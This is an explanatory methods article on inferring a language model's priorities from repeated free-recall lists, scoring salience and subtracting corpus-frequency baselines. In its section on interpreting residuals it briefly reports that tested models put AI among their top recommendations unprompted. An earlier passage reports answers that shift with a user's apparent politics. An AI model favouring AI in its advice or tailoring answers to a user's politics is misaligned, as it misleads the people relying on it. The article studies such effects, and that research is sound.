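# Inferring a language model's priorities from what it lists, after adjusting for how often each item appears in text

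## What the method tries to measure

Frequency-adjusted recall is a proposed way to infer a language model's priorities from the items it names in answer to an open question. A researcher asks the model the same question many times and counts how often it names each item. The researcher then subtracts the count expected from how common the item is in ordinary text, and considers whether the remainder reflects anything about the model's priorities.

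Suppose a model is asked "What are humanity's biggest problems?" in 100 separate conversations, and it lists climate change 97 times and antimicrobial resistance 9 times. (The figures are invented.) The model may give climate change higher priority, but several other things could produce the same counts. Web pages about the world's problems mention climate change very often, so a model trained on them may list it often too, regardless of which problem it would favor if both competed for the same money. The model may also be reporting what people commonly regard as the biggest problems, which is a fair reading of the question. And the answer can depend on who is asking. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) reports that ChatGPT put climate change and environmental degradation first among the world's three biggest problems for a neutral user and for one with Democratic leanings, but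 put environmental degradation third for a user with Republican leanings.

### How a model comes to produce a list

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word), given the text so far. Developers train it on a large body of text, the training corpus, by adjusting its internal numbers until it gives more probability to the token that actually came next. *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* (Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt, 2026) indexed the entire 7.4-trillion-token corpus behind two models of the OLMo family, whose developers publish their training data. This first stage of training produces a base model, which continues text and does little else. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found that in this stage, the number of times a fact appears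 in the corpus strongly predicts whether the model recalls it correctly, and that the relation emerges early.

Developers then turn the base model into an assistant by training it further on example answers, on judgements about which of two answers is better, and on rewards for results that a program can check, such as working code. This post-training changes what the model names. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) gave one OLMo model the instruction "Pick a word" after each stage of its training. The base model never produced "serendipity" in 199 answers. After the model was trained on example answers, "serendipity" was its most common reply, with 27 of 198 (14%), and after two further stages the share fell to 7% and then 2%. Parikh points out that part of any such jump comes from the base model learning to answer a question at all. Post-training also tends to narrow the range of answers.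 *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) compares fifty completions of each of eight vague prompts, such as "Think of a food...", from a base model and its post-trained version, and the post-trained version kept to fewer topics in every domain.

To write an answer, the software draws one token at random according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draws favor the most likely tokens. At temperature T, a token's probability is proportional to exp(score / T), where the score is the model's raw score for that token. If three candidate tokens have probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10 at a temperature of 1, they have probabilities of roughly 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02 at a temperature of 0.5, and the first token's probability approaches 1 as the temperature approaches zero. Lowering the temperature can therefore make a modestly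 more likely token account for nearly all the counts, even though the model hasn't changed.

The 97 mentions in the example are therefore an estimate of one model's probability of naming climate change at one temperature, not the votes of a hundred respondents. Researchers cannot always set the temperature. Parikh requested a temperature of zero from 105 models through a commercial service, but 47 of them, including every Claude model and every GPT model from GPT-5 on, gave answers as varied as before.

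### Priority as weight under competition

A priority here is a stable tendency to give one consideration more weight than another when the two compete. For example, a model may be drafting a budget that can pay for either flood defences or new antibiotics. If it keeps funding the flood defences across different wordings, countries and sums, it gives climate adaptation priority over antimicrobial resistance in that kind of decision. This definition concerns only behaviour. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) similarly defines preferences as dispositions to choose one thing over another, which avoids the question of whether AI systems are conscious or feel pleasure.

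A model can have learned about an item without giving it priority. Parikh's models gave "orange" in only 3 of 828 answers to a request for a fruit, though they had surely learned the word.

Ease of retrieval is harder to tell apart from priority, because it too makes an item appear often and early. Blumer, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs*, treat listing and comparing as separate tasks for this reason, and note that a model might favour the first items on a list merely because they are more accessible to it. They had a model invent about 200 names of fictional cities, which included runs of names on a shared theme, such as seasons or compass directions. They then asked several models to choose between pairs of names. The models generally preferred names from later runs, though within a run Gemini 3 Flash leaned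 towards the earlier names. A choice between fictional city names has no stakes, so the finding is only a warning for lists of problems or values, but it shows that order of recall can differ from order of preference.

A model can also believe that people consider something important without giving it any priority itself. When Mozafari and colleagues asked the OLMo models which of two people, places or products was more popular, the resulting rankings closely followed how often each one appeared in the corpus. Those answers are estimates of fame, and a model's list of humanity's biggest problems may similarly be an estimate of what other people would list.

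### Three kinds of evidence, for honesty and privacy

Researchers have three main ways to infer a model's priorities, and an example with two values, honesty and privacy, shows how these methods differ.

Free recall means answering an open question by naming items, with no options supplied. A researcher could ask a model "What are the most important values?" a few hundred times and count how often it names honesty and privacy. The nearest published figure comes from Parikh, who asked each model for a virtue in one word, and 23% of the answers were "honesty". The wording of an open question determines which items can be answers, so that figure is of little use for privacy, which people usually describe as a right or an interest and seldom as a virtue.

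A stated preference is a model's answer to a direct request to rate, rank or compare items. In *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?*, Chiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked two models questions such as "Which is more important to uphold" about pairs of values. They covered every pair from a set of 16 values, including truthfulness and privacy, in both orders and five wordings, for a total of 1,200 questions per model. Survey researchers also distinguish between what people name in answer to an open question and how they rate items when asked directly. Since 1935, Gallup has asked Americans to name, in their own words, the most important problem facing the country. *Crowdsourced Adaptive Surveys* (2024) describes a design that starts with a similar open question, then has participants rate on a five-point scale how important each issue is to them personally.

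In a choice task, the model must pick an option that favours one item over another. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) gives an example from DailyDilemmas, a collection of 1,360 everyday ethical dilemmas, in which the model decides whether Emma should publicly disclose her health status. Disclosure counts towards honesty, courage, compassion and several other values, and silence counts towards privacy and independence, so one decision cannot show which value determined the choice. Chiu and colleagues therefore treat thousands of dilemmas as contests between values and compute a rating for each value from its wins and losses, much as chess federations rate players.

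Researchers disagree about whether a choice must have consequences to count as a revealed preference. Chiu and colleagues apply the term to choices in their written scenarios. Wang and colleagues are stricter. They require the model to perform the task it picked, and they reject an earlier trolley-problem experiment because its case was hypothetical. Emma's dilemma would not meet their standard either. The broader sense of "choice task" covers both designs, though a choice with consequences is better evidence of a priority than a judgment about a written scenario.

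A priority is the weight a model gives something when that thing competes with others, so choice tasks come closest to measuring it. The case for free recall therefore has to rest on the weaknesses of direct questions and forced comparisons. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the two models that Chiu and colleagues questioned, ranked privacy 14th of 16 values when asked directly but first when making choices. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026) also reports that the value priorities of ten models shift between an abstract questionnaire and concrete conflicts. Forced comparisons can introduce order effects. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose whichever baby name came first in 82% of the comparisons that Blumer and colleagues ran. An open question has no first option to favour and names no value for the model to endorse. There is also some precedent for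 trusting what a model does with a text over what it says about it. *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* (2025) infers from models' summaries which information they treat as important. These inferred scores were highly stable, while the consistency of the models' direct ratings of importance varied from model to model.

### From lists to priorities in five steps

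The inference runs as follows, and each step needs an assumption of its own.

1. Collect lists. The researcher asks the open question many times, in fresh conversations and in more than one wording. The assumption is that the lists reflect a standing disposition of the model and not a quirk of one prompt. This can fail badly. Wigler and Tsfasman (2026), in *Reach Into The CHOIR*, added an instruction to push beyond first instincts, and for 65 of 100 prompts more than half of the concepts that came back were new.

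2. Score the items. The researcher merges different names for the same thing and gives each item a salience score, a number that rises with how often and how early the item appears. Here one has to assume that the merging does not decide the outcome (is "environmental degradation" the same problem as "climate change"?) and that frequent, early mention carries at least some information about weight.

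3. Set a baseline. From counts in a body of text, the researcher estimates how often the model would name each item if frequency alone governed its lists. The text must resemble what the model learned from. Mozafari and colleagues could count the actual corpus because OLMo's is public, and they left other models out because theirs usually are not. For most commercial models the researcher has to count a stand-in.

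4. Subtract. The residual is the salience score minus the baseline, and a positive one means that the model names the item more than frequency predicts. This step assumes that frequency and priority are separable. They may well not be. People write more about what they care about, and a model could acquire a real priority for climate change from the very abundance of text that the baseline removes. A residual near zero would then be no sign of indifference.

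5. Interpret. The researcher reads a positive residual as a sign of priority, on the assumption that nothing else produced it.

The last assumption is the hardest to meet. Kwon and Zou (2026), in *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, gave models nearly empty prompts and recorded the topics they wrote about. GPT-OSS, a family of models from OpenAI, wrote about mathematics 24.6% of the time and programming 27.1%, whereas the most frequent topic for Meta's Llama was literature, at 9.1%. Mathematics surely makes up far less than a quarter of the web, so a baseline from web text would leave GPT-OSS with a large positive residual for it. Heavy training on mathematical problems is a likelier cause than a tendency to prioritize mathematics over other things when they compete. *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a case closer to values. Every model tested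 put AI among its top five recommendations more than half the time, although the prompts never mentioned it. We can't tell from the counts alone whether that comes from the corpus, from post-training or from a real priority. The first four steps can accurately describe what a model names unusually often even when the fifth is mistaken.

### Published attempts

A search of arXiv and the wider web in October 2026 found no study that carries out all five steps on values, AI risks or world problems, though one may exist under another name. Evidence for the separate steps comes mostly from simpler tasks, such as naming a tree or judging which of two people is better known.

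Wigler and Tsfasman's study is the closest to this method. They had nine models produce ranked lists of up to 25 answers to each of 100 open prompts, including one on the meaning of life, then grouped the answers into concepts and gave each concept a salience score. These are the method's first two steps. Their baseline, however, doesn't adjust for how often a concept appears in text. They shuffled the concepts among the models 1,000 times to test whether the models agreed with one another more than chance would predict, which they did on 93 of the 100 prompts. Models could easily pass this test by all naming a concept that is common on the web.

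Parikh compares answers with word frequency and finds that frequency alone seldom predicts the winning answer. However, the answers are single words pooled across models, and Parikh draws no conclusion about priorities. Mozafari and colleagues have the best frequency counts but no recall task to compare them with. *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025) moves from recall towards behaviour. It describes giving each model three open invitations to talk about anything, 100 times each, then ranking the recurring themes and using the top ones as topics in a later experiment. It does not correct for how common those themes are in text.

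*The AIs seem like EAs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes an informal test on world problems. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to direct donations to where they do the most good. Ten models were asked where they would give money away. Five gave answers that committed to the movement's principles, though the question didn't mention them, and two more gave answers that drew favourably on its frameworks or organisations. The other three still ranked effective global health programmes first or second. The post ranks causes by the order in which the models listed them, without adjusting for how often each cause appears in text. Effective altruists have written a great deal about where to give, so the models may be favouring those causes or repeating that literature. The third and fourth steps would be needed to distinguish between these explanations.

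## Turning repeated lists into salience scores

Anthropologists have collected and scored lists like these for about half a century. They ask people to name, for example, all the fruits they know or the things a person needs for a good life, and record the answers in order. Most of the method carries over to language models, but so does an old ambiguity about what salience means. In *AnthroTools*, a guide to their software for analysing such lists, Purzycki and Jamieson-Lane (2017) describe salience as an item's accessibility in the mind, its importance, or both.

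### Collecting the lists

The researcher first writes several wordings of the same question, such as "What are humanity's biggest problems?" and "List the most serious problems facing the world." Averaging in answers to a different question, such as "Which problems do governments neglect?", would produce a score that measures neither seriousness nor neglect. Keddem, Barg and Frasso (2021), in *Practical Guidance for Studies Using Freelisting Interviews*, draw on 16 of their own health studies and recommend piloting every question. They treat short lists as a sign that the question may be badly conceived. With a model, a pilot also shows which wordings produce essays, refusals or requests for clarification instead of lists.

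The researcher then has to choose between a fixed and an open list length. Keddem and colleagues prefer to let people list as much as they like. People need the room because, as Brewer (2002) points out in *Supplementary Interviewing Techniques to Maximize Output in Free Listing Tasks*, they often leave out items they know, either because they forget them or because they don't realise that they should be exhaustive. But with an open length, one model may habitually stop at five problems and another at fifteen, and the second will mention almost everything more often. Asking for exactly ten removes that difference but makes the first model add five problems it would otherwise have left out. The safest approach is to collect both kinds of list and score them separately.

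Factors other than priority also affect the order of a list. *Information Retrieval during Free Listing Is Biased by Memory* found that recent use and personal memories influenced which medicinal plants residents of a community in north-eastern Brazil listed, and in what order. In a language model, the items already listed can affect later ones, because the model predicts each new item from the text so far. If "climate change" makes "biodiversity loss" more likely to follow, listing it early can lead the model to list several environmental problems. Comparing how often "biodiversity loss" appears after "climate change" with how often it appears in lists without "climate change" gives a rough measure of this effect.

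Each list should come from a new conversation with any memory feature switched off, because an earlier list in the same conversation would influence the next one. The prompt should reveal nothing about the user, because the user's apparent politics can change the order of the list. The researcher should record the model version, date and temperature, and decide beforehand whether to count a refusal as an empty list or exclude it from the total.

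### The effect of the answer format

A program can split an answer into items most easily if the model replies in JSON, a notation that software uses to exchange labelled values, but asking for JSON changes the answers. Parikh (2026), in *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models*, repeated the One-Word Census, changing only the reply instruction. Instead of "Reply with one word only", the prompt asked for JSON with a single field for the word, but nothing enforced that format. The 44 models answered 31 prompts, such as "Name a tree" and "Pick a word", four times each at a requested temperature of 1.

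When asked to pick a word, the models gave the most common answer, "serendipity", 41% of the time in ordinary chat and 64% of the time in JSON. The number of different words fell from 52 in chat to 36 in JSON. Across all prompts, Parikh measured how surprising each model's answers were, given the other models' answers. An answer that makes up half of the others' replies has 1 bit of surprise, and one that makes up a quarter has 2 bits. The average fell from 1.80 bits in chat to 1.58 in JSON.

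The effect depended on the format. XML lowered the average by about as much as JSON, YAML and CSV had no significant effect, and asking for the answer in square brackets raised the average by 0.13 bits. Models receive training in JSON and XML so they can operate software tools, and Parikh thinks this training explains most of the effect, although the corpus probably contributes too. Enforcing JSON in software added almost nothing to the effect of asking for it. A lower sampling temperature is also an unlikely cause, since individual models varied their answers nearly as much in JSON as in chat.

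Researchers measuring salience need to know whether the format changes which item is most common. For the 44 models together, the most common answer was the same across formats in 28 of the 31 categories. The other three had weak favourites to begin with. For example, "ant" was the most common insect in chat, at 43%, while "butterfly" was the most common in JSON, at 60%.

Individual models were much less stable. Parikh took 144 cases in which a model kept giving an answer other than the general favourite, and sampled each case 20 times in each format. The answers shifted significantly between formats in 76 cases (53%). Claude Fable 5 never named cerulean as a colour in chat but always did in JSON. GPT-5.6 Terra named mango as its fruit in all 20 chat runs and apple in all 20 JSON runs, while Fable 5 named mango every time in chat and 19 times out of 20 in JSON. A researcher therefore can't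 use the format effect estimated on one model to correct another.

Parikh tested one-word answers, with one wording per format. Lists may be less sensitive to format, since an item that loses first place can still appear in second. But Parikh also found a parsing problem that would affect lists at least as much. Two of the models produced valid CSV only about 1% of the time, and the program extracted fragments from their other replies that looked like unusual answers. For Granite, one of the two, this created a false rise of 1.49 bits. In a list study, the same kind of error would count items the model never listed. It is better to collect ordinary numbered lists, split them afterwards, check a sample by hand, and treat JSON as a separate condition.

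### Three scores for the same lists

The simplest salience score is the mention share. If F of the N lists contain the item, then

mention share = F / N

Smith's S, the standard score in freelisting research, also uses position. In a list of n items, the item in position k scores

(n + 1 − k) / n

The first item in a list of n scores 1 and the last scores 1/n. S is the sum of an item's scores divided by N, the number of lists, so lists that omit the item contribute zero. Averaging only over the lists that contain the item can rank items very differently. In the sample data that Purzycki and Jamieson-Lane supply with their software, 20 imaginary people list fruits. Peach has the highest average of the eight fruits among the people who listed it (0.875), but the lowest S (0.0875), because only two people listed it.

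Some versions of the formula, including the one that Keddem and colleagues print, leave out the "+ 1". The last item in a list then scores zero, as if nobody had named it, so a study should state which version it used.

Sutrop's cognitive salience index, from 2001, divides the mention share by the item's mean position in the lists that include it:

index = F / (N × mean position)

Suppose that four runs of a model produce the following lists. (They are invented.)

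| Position | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | war | war | pandemics | environmental degradation |
| 2 | climate change | climate change | climate change | inequality |
| 3 | poverty | poverty | biodiversity loss | poverty |
| 4 | biodiversity loss | inequality | poverty | pandemics |
| 5 | pandemics | environmental degradation | inequality | biodiversity loss |

Climate change comes second in three lists, and each second place scores (5 + 1 − 2) / 5 = 0.8. Its S is therefore (0.8 + 0.8 + 0.8 + 0) / 4 = 0.60, and its index is 3 / (4 × 2) = 0.375, or 0.38 after rounding. The scores for all seven items are:

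| Item | Mention share | Smith's S | Sutrop's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| poverty | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.31 |
| climate change | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.38 |
| war | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| pandemics | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| inequality | 0.75 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| biodiversity loss | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.19 |
| environmental degradation | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.17 |

Each score ranks a different problem first. Poverty has the highest mention share because it appears in every list. Climate change has the highest Smith's S because its three second places raise its score. War leads on Sutrop's index, although half the lists omit it, because the index weights first place so heavily. Moving from second position to first doubles an item's index if its mention share stays the same.

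The same thing happens with real data. In *Beauty, elegance, grace, and sexiness compared*, German speakers wrote down words they associated with elegance. Of these speakers, 28.7% listed "aesthetics" and only 18.0% listed "grace". But "grace" came earlier on average (position 2.89 against 5.09), so it scored higher on Sutrop's index (0.062 against 0.056).

Smith's S is sensitive to list length. The third item scores 0.33 in a list of three and 0.90 in a list of twenty, so adding items to the end of a model's list can raise the S of earlier items. Sutrop's index avoids this problem because it uses the position itself. *Food Salience and the Nutrition Transition in Kiribati* describes another remedy, rescaling each respondent's scores to sum to 1. The first item then receives 0.33 in a list of five and 0.18 in a list of ten.

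Robbins, Nolan and Chen (2017) present the B′ measure in *An Improved Measure of Cognitive Salience in Free Listing Tasks*. It combines list position with frequency on a scale from 0 to 1, and is designed to make scores comparable whatever the length of the lists or the number of respondents. In *Fellowship Profile Series 1*, Chen describes using it on lists of traditional foods from Marshall Islanders in Arkansas, where breadfruit scored well above the other foods in both spoken and written lists.

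These scores give different weights to being named often and being named early, so none of them is the correct one. Bimler and Uusküla (2021), in *Two Indices Are Better than One*, show with colour terms, animals and body parts that frequency and mean position are related, but imperfectly and nonlinearly. They recommend plotting the two on separate axes as well as combining them. For inferring priorities, the mention share is a reasonable main score because it is the easiest to interpret and is in the same units as the baseline, which is an expected mention rate. Mean position can be reported beside it.

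### One item or three

So far, climate change, biodiversity loss and environmental degradation have been separate items. Suppose the researcher instead codes all three as "environment" and counts only the first mention in each list. The merged item appears in every list, in positions 2, 2, 2 and 1. With the same answers from the model, it has a mention share of 1.00, an S of 0.85 and an index of 0.57, so it ties with poverty on mention share and leads on the other two scores.

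After merging, every list names the environment twice, so S also depends on how repeats are treated. Purzycki and Jamieson-Lane's software can keep the first mention (S = 0.85 in this example), average the mentions (0.60) or add them up (1.20). The sum is above the highest possible score for a single item. *Parental perspectives on children's social learning in four cultures* counts only first mentions, because repeats can inflate S.

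Merging the three items also affects the baseline, because the corpus count must then include passages that use any of the three names. This count is the sum of the three separate counts, with passages that use more than one name counted only once. A mention share can never exceed 1, so merging may raise the baseline more than the score and turn a positive residual into a negative one. It does more harm to merge the items in the lists but search the corpus only for "climate change", because the text count will be too low and the model will seem to name the environment more than frequency predicts.

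Keddem and colleagues merge answers in rounds, first grammatical forms ("smell" and "smells"), then synonyms ("scent"), then related concepts ("perfume" and "deodorant"). Most people would accept merging "pandemic" with "pandemics", or "global warming" with "climate change". Merging related concepts is more open to dispute. Environmental degradation arguably includes both climate change and biodiversity loss, but money for flood defences does little for endangered species. The best guide to how far to merge is the comparison that the scores will be used for. If a choice task will compare climate change with pandemics, the lists need a separate code for climate change.

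These decisions can affect a large share of the data. In *Differences and similarities in the conceptualization of COVID-19 and other diseases*, Italian participants listed words that they associated with six terms, including "virus" and "flu". The researchers merged only spelling variants and plurals, and for each term, 69% to 74% of the different words appeared in only one person's list. Coders therefore decide whether to keep most of these rare answers as items. For *Where there's smoke, there's fire*, a study of what health workers know about e-cigarettes, the researchers merged "teenagers", "teens", "youth" and "kids" into "young people", but kept the original lists to check the intended meaning afterwards.

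Blind double coding makes it harder for a coder's expectations to influence the result. Two people assign the codes independently, without knowing which model or wording produced each list. In this method they shouldn't know the corpus counts either, because someone hoping for a large residual could get one by merging generously. In *Witchcraft, Envy, and Norm Enforcement in Mauritius*, two coders who were blind to the experimental conditions reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.75 on free lists, and the first author settled their disagreements. Kappa corrects agreement for chance:

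kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two coders agree on 90% of items and would agree on 60% by chance, kappa is 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75. The 95% confidence interval for kappa in the Mauritius study ran from 0.56 to 0.94, so the true agreement could have been anywhere from mediocre to excellent.

Kappa can be misleadingly low when one code accounts for most of the answers, as climate change might. Gwet's AC1, a related statistic, is less sensitive to this. The study of parents in four cultures double-coded 10% of its answers into 27 categories and reports 85% agreement and an AC1 of 0.89. Correcting for chance can't raise the agreement figure, so the two numbers must come from different calculations, and a study should explain how it obtained each.

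Two people can apply a codebook in the same way even if its categories are poorly chosen, so high agreement doesn't show that the categories are right. Researchers should finalize the codebook before they calculate any scores, then report the results under both a fine and a coarse version. Biodiversity loss, for example, may be salient only when it is counted as part of "environment".

### Why a thousand runs are not a thousand respondents

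As a rule of thumb, Keddem and colleagues consider 20 interviews enough for a homogeneous group, because further interviews will probably add little that is new. Each interview adds a person with different memories and experiences, whereas another run of a language model adds only one more draw from the same probabilities. A thousand runs can measure those probabilities precisely for one wording of the question, but they can't show how the model's answers would change with a different wording.

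This matters for any statistic that treats each list as if a different person wrote it. Cultural consensus analysis, for example, uses agreement between respondents to test whether they share one body of knowledge, and it assumes that they answer independently. Repeated runs of one model would often pass this test because the same model wrote every list. Lists from 40 different models are a little better, but those models learned from overlapping text, so they can't be counted as 40 independent respondents either.

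Freelisting researchers seldom report how uncertain their scores are. Major-Smith and Purzycki (2025), in *Modeling Uncertainty around Free-list Cultural Salience Scores*, note that most studies rely heavily on single figures and urge researchers to go beyond them. One remedy they demonstrate is the bootstrap, which draws new samples at random from the existing respondents, recalculates S each time and uses the spread of the results as an uncertainty interval. For a language model, the procedure has to resample the wordings as well as the runs. With ten wordings and 50 runs of each, it goes like this:

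1. Draw ten wordings from the ten with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all.
2. For each wording drawn, draw 50 of its lists, again with replacement.
3. Calculate every item's score from the resulting 500 lists.
4. Repeat this several thousand times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the scores.

Leaving out the first step can make the results look far more certain than they are. Suppose that a model names biodiversity loss with an average probability of 0.50, and that this probability varies between wordings with a standard deviation of 0.20. With W wordings and R runs of each, the standard error of the mention share is

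√(0.20² / W + 0.21 / (W × R))

where 0.21 is the average variance between runs of the same wording. For ten wordings and 50 runs, the standard error is 0.066. A researcher who treated the 500 lists as independent respondents would report 0.022, a third of the true figure. Collecting ten times as many runs would barely help, since the standard error would fall only to 0.064. Spreading the original 500 lists over 20 wordings would bring it down to 0.049.

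Adding wordings is therefore usually more useful than adding runs. The wordings have to be truly different, though, because ten near-copies of one sentence will produce a narrow interval that is a poor guide to results under other ways of asking. Three or four wordings are too few for a reliable bootstrap, so it is more honest to show the result for each one separately.

To compare two items, the researcher should calculate the difference between their scores in each resample and report the range of those differences. Comparing separate intervals can mislead because the items' positions in a list depend on each other. A run that puts war first, for example, cannot also put pandemics first. The same method applies to a difference between chat and JSON. Parikh tested the effect of format with the 44 models as the units and again with the 31 prompts, and the JSON effect was significant both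 times.

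## Choosing the frequency baseline

To estimate the baseline, the researcher has to decide what counts as an occurrence of an item and which text to search. Either decision can change which items the model seems to name unusually often.

### Counting a concept under all its names

The researcher first needs a list of the names that people use for each item, which for climate change might include "global warming", "climate crisis" and "climate breakdown". In *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?*, He, He and colleagues (2025) took entries from Wikidata, a public database of people, places and things. They then searched Dolma, an 11-terabyte corpus used to train the OLMo models, for every alias of each entry and added up the matches. They had first tried programs that recognise names in context, but found them either imprecise or far too slow.

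Publishing the count for each of an item's names, as well as the total, lets readers see whether one doubtful alias supplies most of that total. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly separates the frequency of an entity from the frequency of each of its "surface forms".

Adding the counts for "climate change" and "anthropogenic climate change" would count each use of the longer phrase twice, because it contains the shorter one. Mozafari and colleagues removed such overlaps from their OLMo counts. Overlaps between different items need a separate correction. If the codebook has codes for both war and nuclear war, the researcher should subtract the count for "nuclear war" from the count for "war", and probably the counts for "Cold War" and "war on drugs" too.

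Ambiguous words are harder to count. "Justice" may be a value, a judge's title or part of a ministry's name, and "security" may refer to an airport queue or a pension. The simplest remedy is to read a random sample of the matches. In an invented example, if 30 of 200 sampled passages use "security" for the value, the researcher would keep 15% of the raw count, with a 95% confidence interval from about 11% to 21%. That interval is wide, but frequencies can differ much more between items. About two-thirds of the named entities that He and colleagues examined occur fewer than 1,000 times in Dolma, and about 5% occur more than 100,000 times.

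Exact matching also misses every mention that doesn't use a listed name, such as "it" or "this crisis". *LMEnt* (2025) describes a corpus of 3.6 billion tokens in which software has marked about 400 million mentions of entities. Only 115 million of the marks come from hyperlinks, and the rest come from programs that match names to encyclopedia entries or trace pronouns and descriptions back to what they refer to. These programs make mistakes, and *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* leaves out entities with a count of zero, partly because the software may have failed to link them.

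A model can learn about climate change from Spanish text about "cambio climático" and German text about "Klimawandel", but it isn't obvious how much such text should add to the expected rate for a list written in English. The researcher can use the count in the prompt's language as the main figure and report the count across all languages beside it.

### What infini-gram can and cannot count

Searching a corpus of several terabytes from start to finish is impractical. Looking up 100 entities took He and colleagues 20 hours that way and 20 minutes with an index. The most widely available index for this work is infini-gram, which Liu, Min and colleagues built from a suffix array (*Infini-gram*, 2024).

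A suffix array is a list of every position in the corpus, sorted alphabetically by the text that begins there. For the seven-word text "war causes poverty and poverty causes war", the sorted positions are 4, 2, 6, 3, 5, 7, 1. The two that begin with "poverty", positions 3 and 5, are next to each other. To count any phrase, the program finds the first and last matching entries in the sorted list and calculates how many entries there are from the first to the last. Liu and colleagues report an average of under 20 milliseconds per count on a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens. Researchers can also add counts from separate corpora, or subtract a subset's count from the count for the full corpus.

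Infini-gram's *API Endpoint* documentation explains several limits that matter for a baseline. The program matches tokens, so a query for "war" matches the token for "war" with a space before it. It will generally miss "War" with a capital letter, and "war" immediately after an opening bracket. If the tokenizer splits "warlord" into "war" and "lord", the query will count that too. A query also counts every occurrence, so one long history of a war can add hundreds to the total.

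Nik Khah (2026) warns in *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* that a count of exact matches is a minimum, because the search misses copies with a curly quotation mark or a different line break. Nik Khah also warns that a zero may mean only that the service was down or the query was malformed, and so began every batch with a sentence known to be in the corpus and discarded the batch if the search didn't find it.

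### Marginal and conditional frequency

All these counts are marginal frequencies, which means they cover the whole corpus, whatever each passage is about. "War" has a very high marginal frequency because it appears in histories, novels, film reviews and descriptions of video games. Few of those passages help a model learn what to write after "Humanity's biggest problems are". The word's conditional frequency, meaning how often it appears where people list the world's problems, may matter more for that.

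The marginal and conditional baselines can rank items in opposite orders. For example, "war" might occur eight times as often as "climate change" in a corpus, while climate change appears in 70% of passages listing world problems and war in only 30%. The marginal baseline would then predict that a model lists war more often, and the conditional baseline would predict the reverse.

There is indirect evidence that counting the right kind of text matters most. To improve a language model's predictions, Liu and colleagues combined them with predictions calculated from phrase counts. Counts from only the relevant part of the corpus, such as biomedical text for biomedical passages, helped about as much as counts from all of it. However, Liu and colleagues were predicting the next token in ordinary documents, not items in a list.

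A conditional count takes five steps:

1. Write the phrases that introduce such passages, such as "the world's biggest problems", "greatest challenges facing humanity" and "most urgent global issues". Using only the words of the prompt would find too few passages and favour one style of writing.
2. Retrieve the documents that contain these phrases, or a random sample if there are too many.
3. Keep only the passages that answer the question. "Humanity's biggest problems will not be solved by war" mentions war without listing it. A charity's claim that "malaria is one of the world's biggest problems" names one problem and ignores the rest, so the researcher needs a rule for such cases.
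4. Code the surviving passages with the codebook used for the model's lists.
5. Divide the number of passages that name each item by the number of passages.

Unlike a raw count, the result is already a mention rate.

Infini-gram accepts queries that join terms with AND and OR, so a researcher could use a single query to count how often any of the introductory phrases occurs near "war", but the count may be unreliable. By default, the program allows a gap of up to 100 tokens between the terms, and if a term has more than 50,000 matches, it examines only 50,000 of the documents that contain it. According to Infini-gram, this document limit can produce false zeros for pairs of simple words, such as "birds AND oil".

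The error could be severe for a word as common as "war". Suppose "war" occurs in 50 million documents, and 600 of them also contain one of the introductory phrases near it. A sample of 50,000 is a thousandth of these documents, so it would contain 0.6 of the 600 on average, and most searches would give an estimate of either zero or about 1,000. Retrieving documents by the rarer introductory phrase and then looking for "war" in their text avoids the problem.

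Even with exact counts, words appearing near each other are weak evidence of what a passage means. *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) uses a similar approximation for facts. It splits text into sentences, reduces words to their dictionary forms and identifies sentences likely to express the fact. Working sentence by sentence is reasonable for a birthplace, but a list of world problems can run over many paragraphs, so the last step needs a human reader or a classifier that a human has checked.

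### Why a conditional baseline can remove the signal

A conditional baseline is the most likely to subtract a priority that the model learned from its corpus. People who list the world's biggest problems usually name what they think deserves attention, so the count measures their priorities, along with fashion and repetition. If a model names climate change in 70% of its lists because 70% of the passages do, the residual for climate change will be zero, regardless of how the model would allocate a budget.

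The same difficulty arises whenever frequency correlates with a real property. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.62, across 215 countries and territories, between the logarithm of a country's area and the logarithm of its count in an OLMo corpus. A model could therefore judge fairly well which of two countries is larger by choosing the one that appears more often in its training data. But about 38% of the variation in log area overlaps with frequency, so subtracting the effect of frequency from the model's judgements would also remove much of their accurate information about size.

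A positive residual from a marginal baseline means the model names an item more often than expected from how common the item's name is in text overall. This may only reflect what human lists usually contain. With a conditional baseline, a positive residual means the model names the item more often than people do when they answer the same question. That is stronger evidence of something specific to the model, though it may come from training text that the researcher didn't count. The conditional baseline can miss a priority that the model shares with the people who wrote its training text, so a study should report results from both baselines.

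The researcher also needs to justify the choice of passages without relying on the result. For a question about where to donate, a baseline built from effective altruist posts would predict very different answers from one built from general advice on giving. The researcher should choose the introductory phrases and the rules for excluding passages before looking at any model's lists.

### Counting contexts instead of occurrences

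Research on human memory suggests also measuring context variability, the number of different contexts in which a word appears in a corpus. *The effects of word frequency and context variability in cued recall* (Criss, Aue and Smith, 2011) illustrates this with two fairly rare words. "Soccer" nearly always appears in writing about sport, whereas "wrist" also appears in writing about anatomy, medicine and jewellery. Among world problems, "antimicrobial resistance" probably appears in few contexts, like "soccer", and "inequality" in many, like "wrist".

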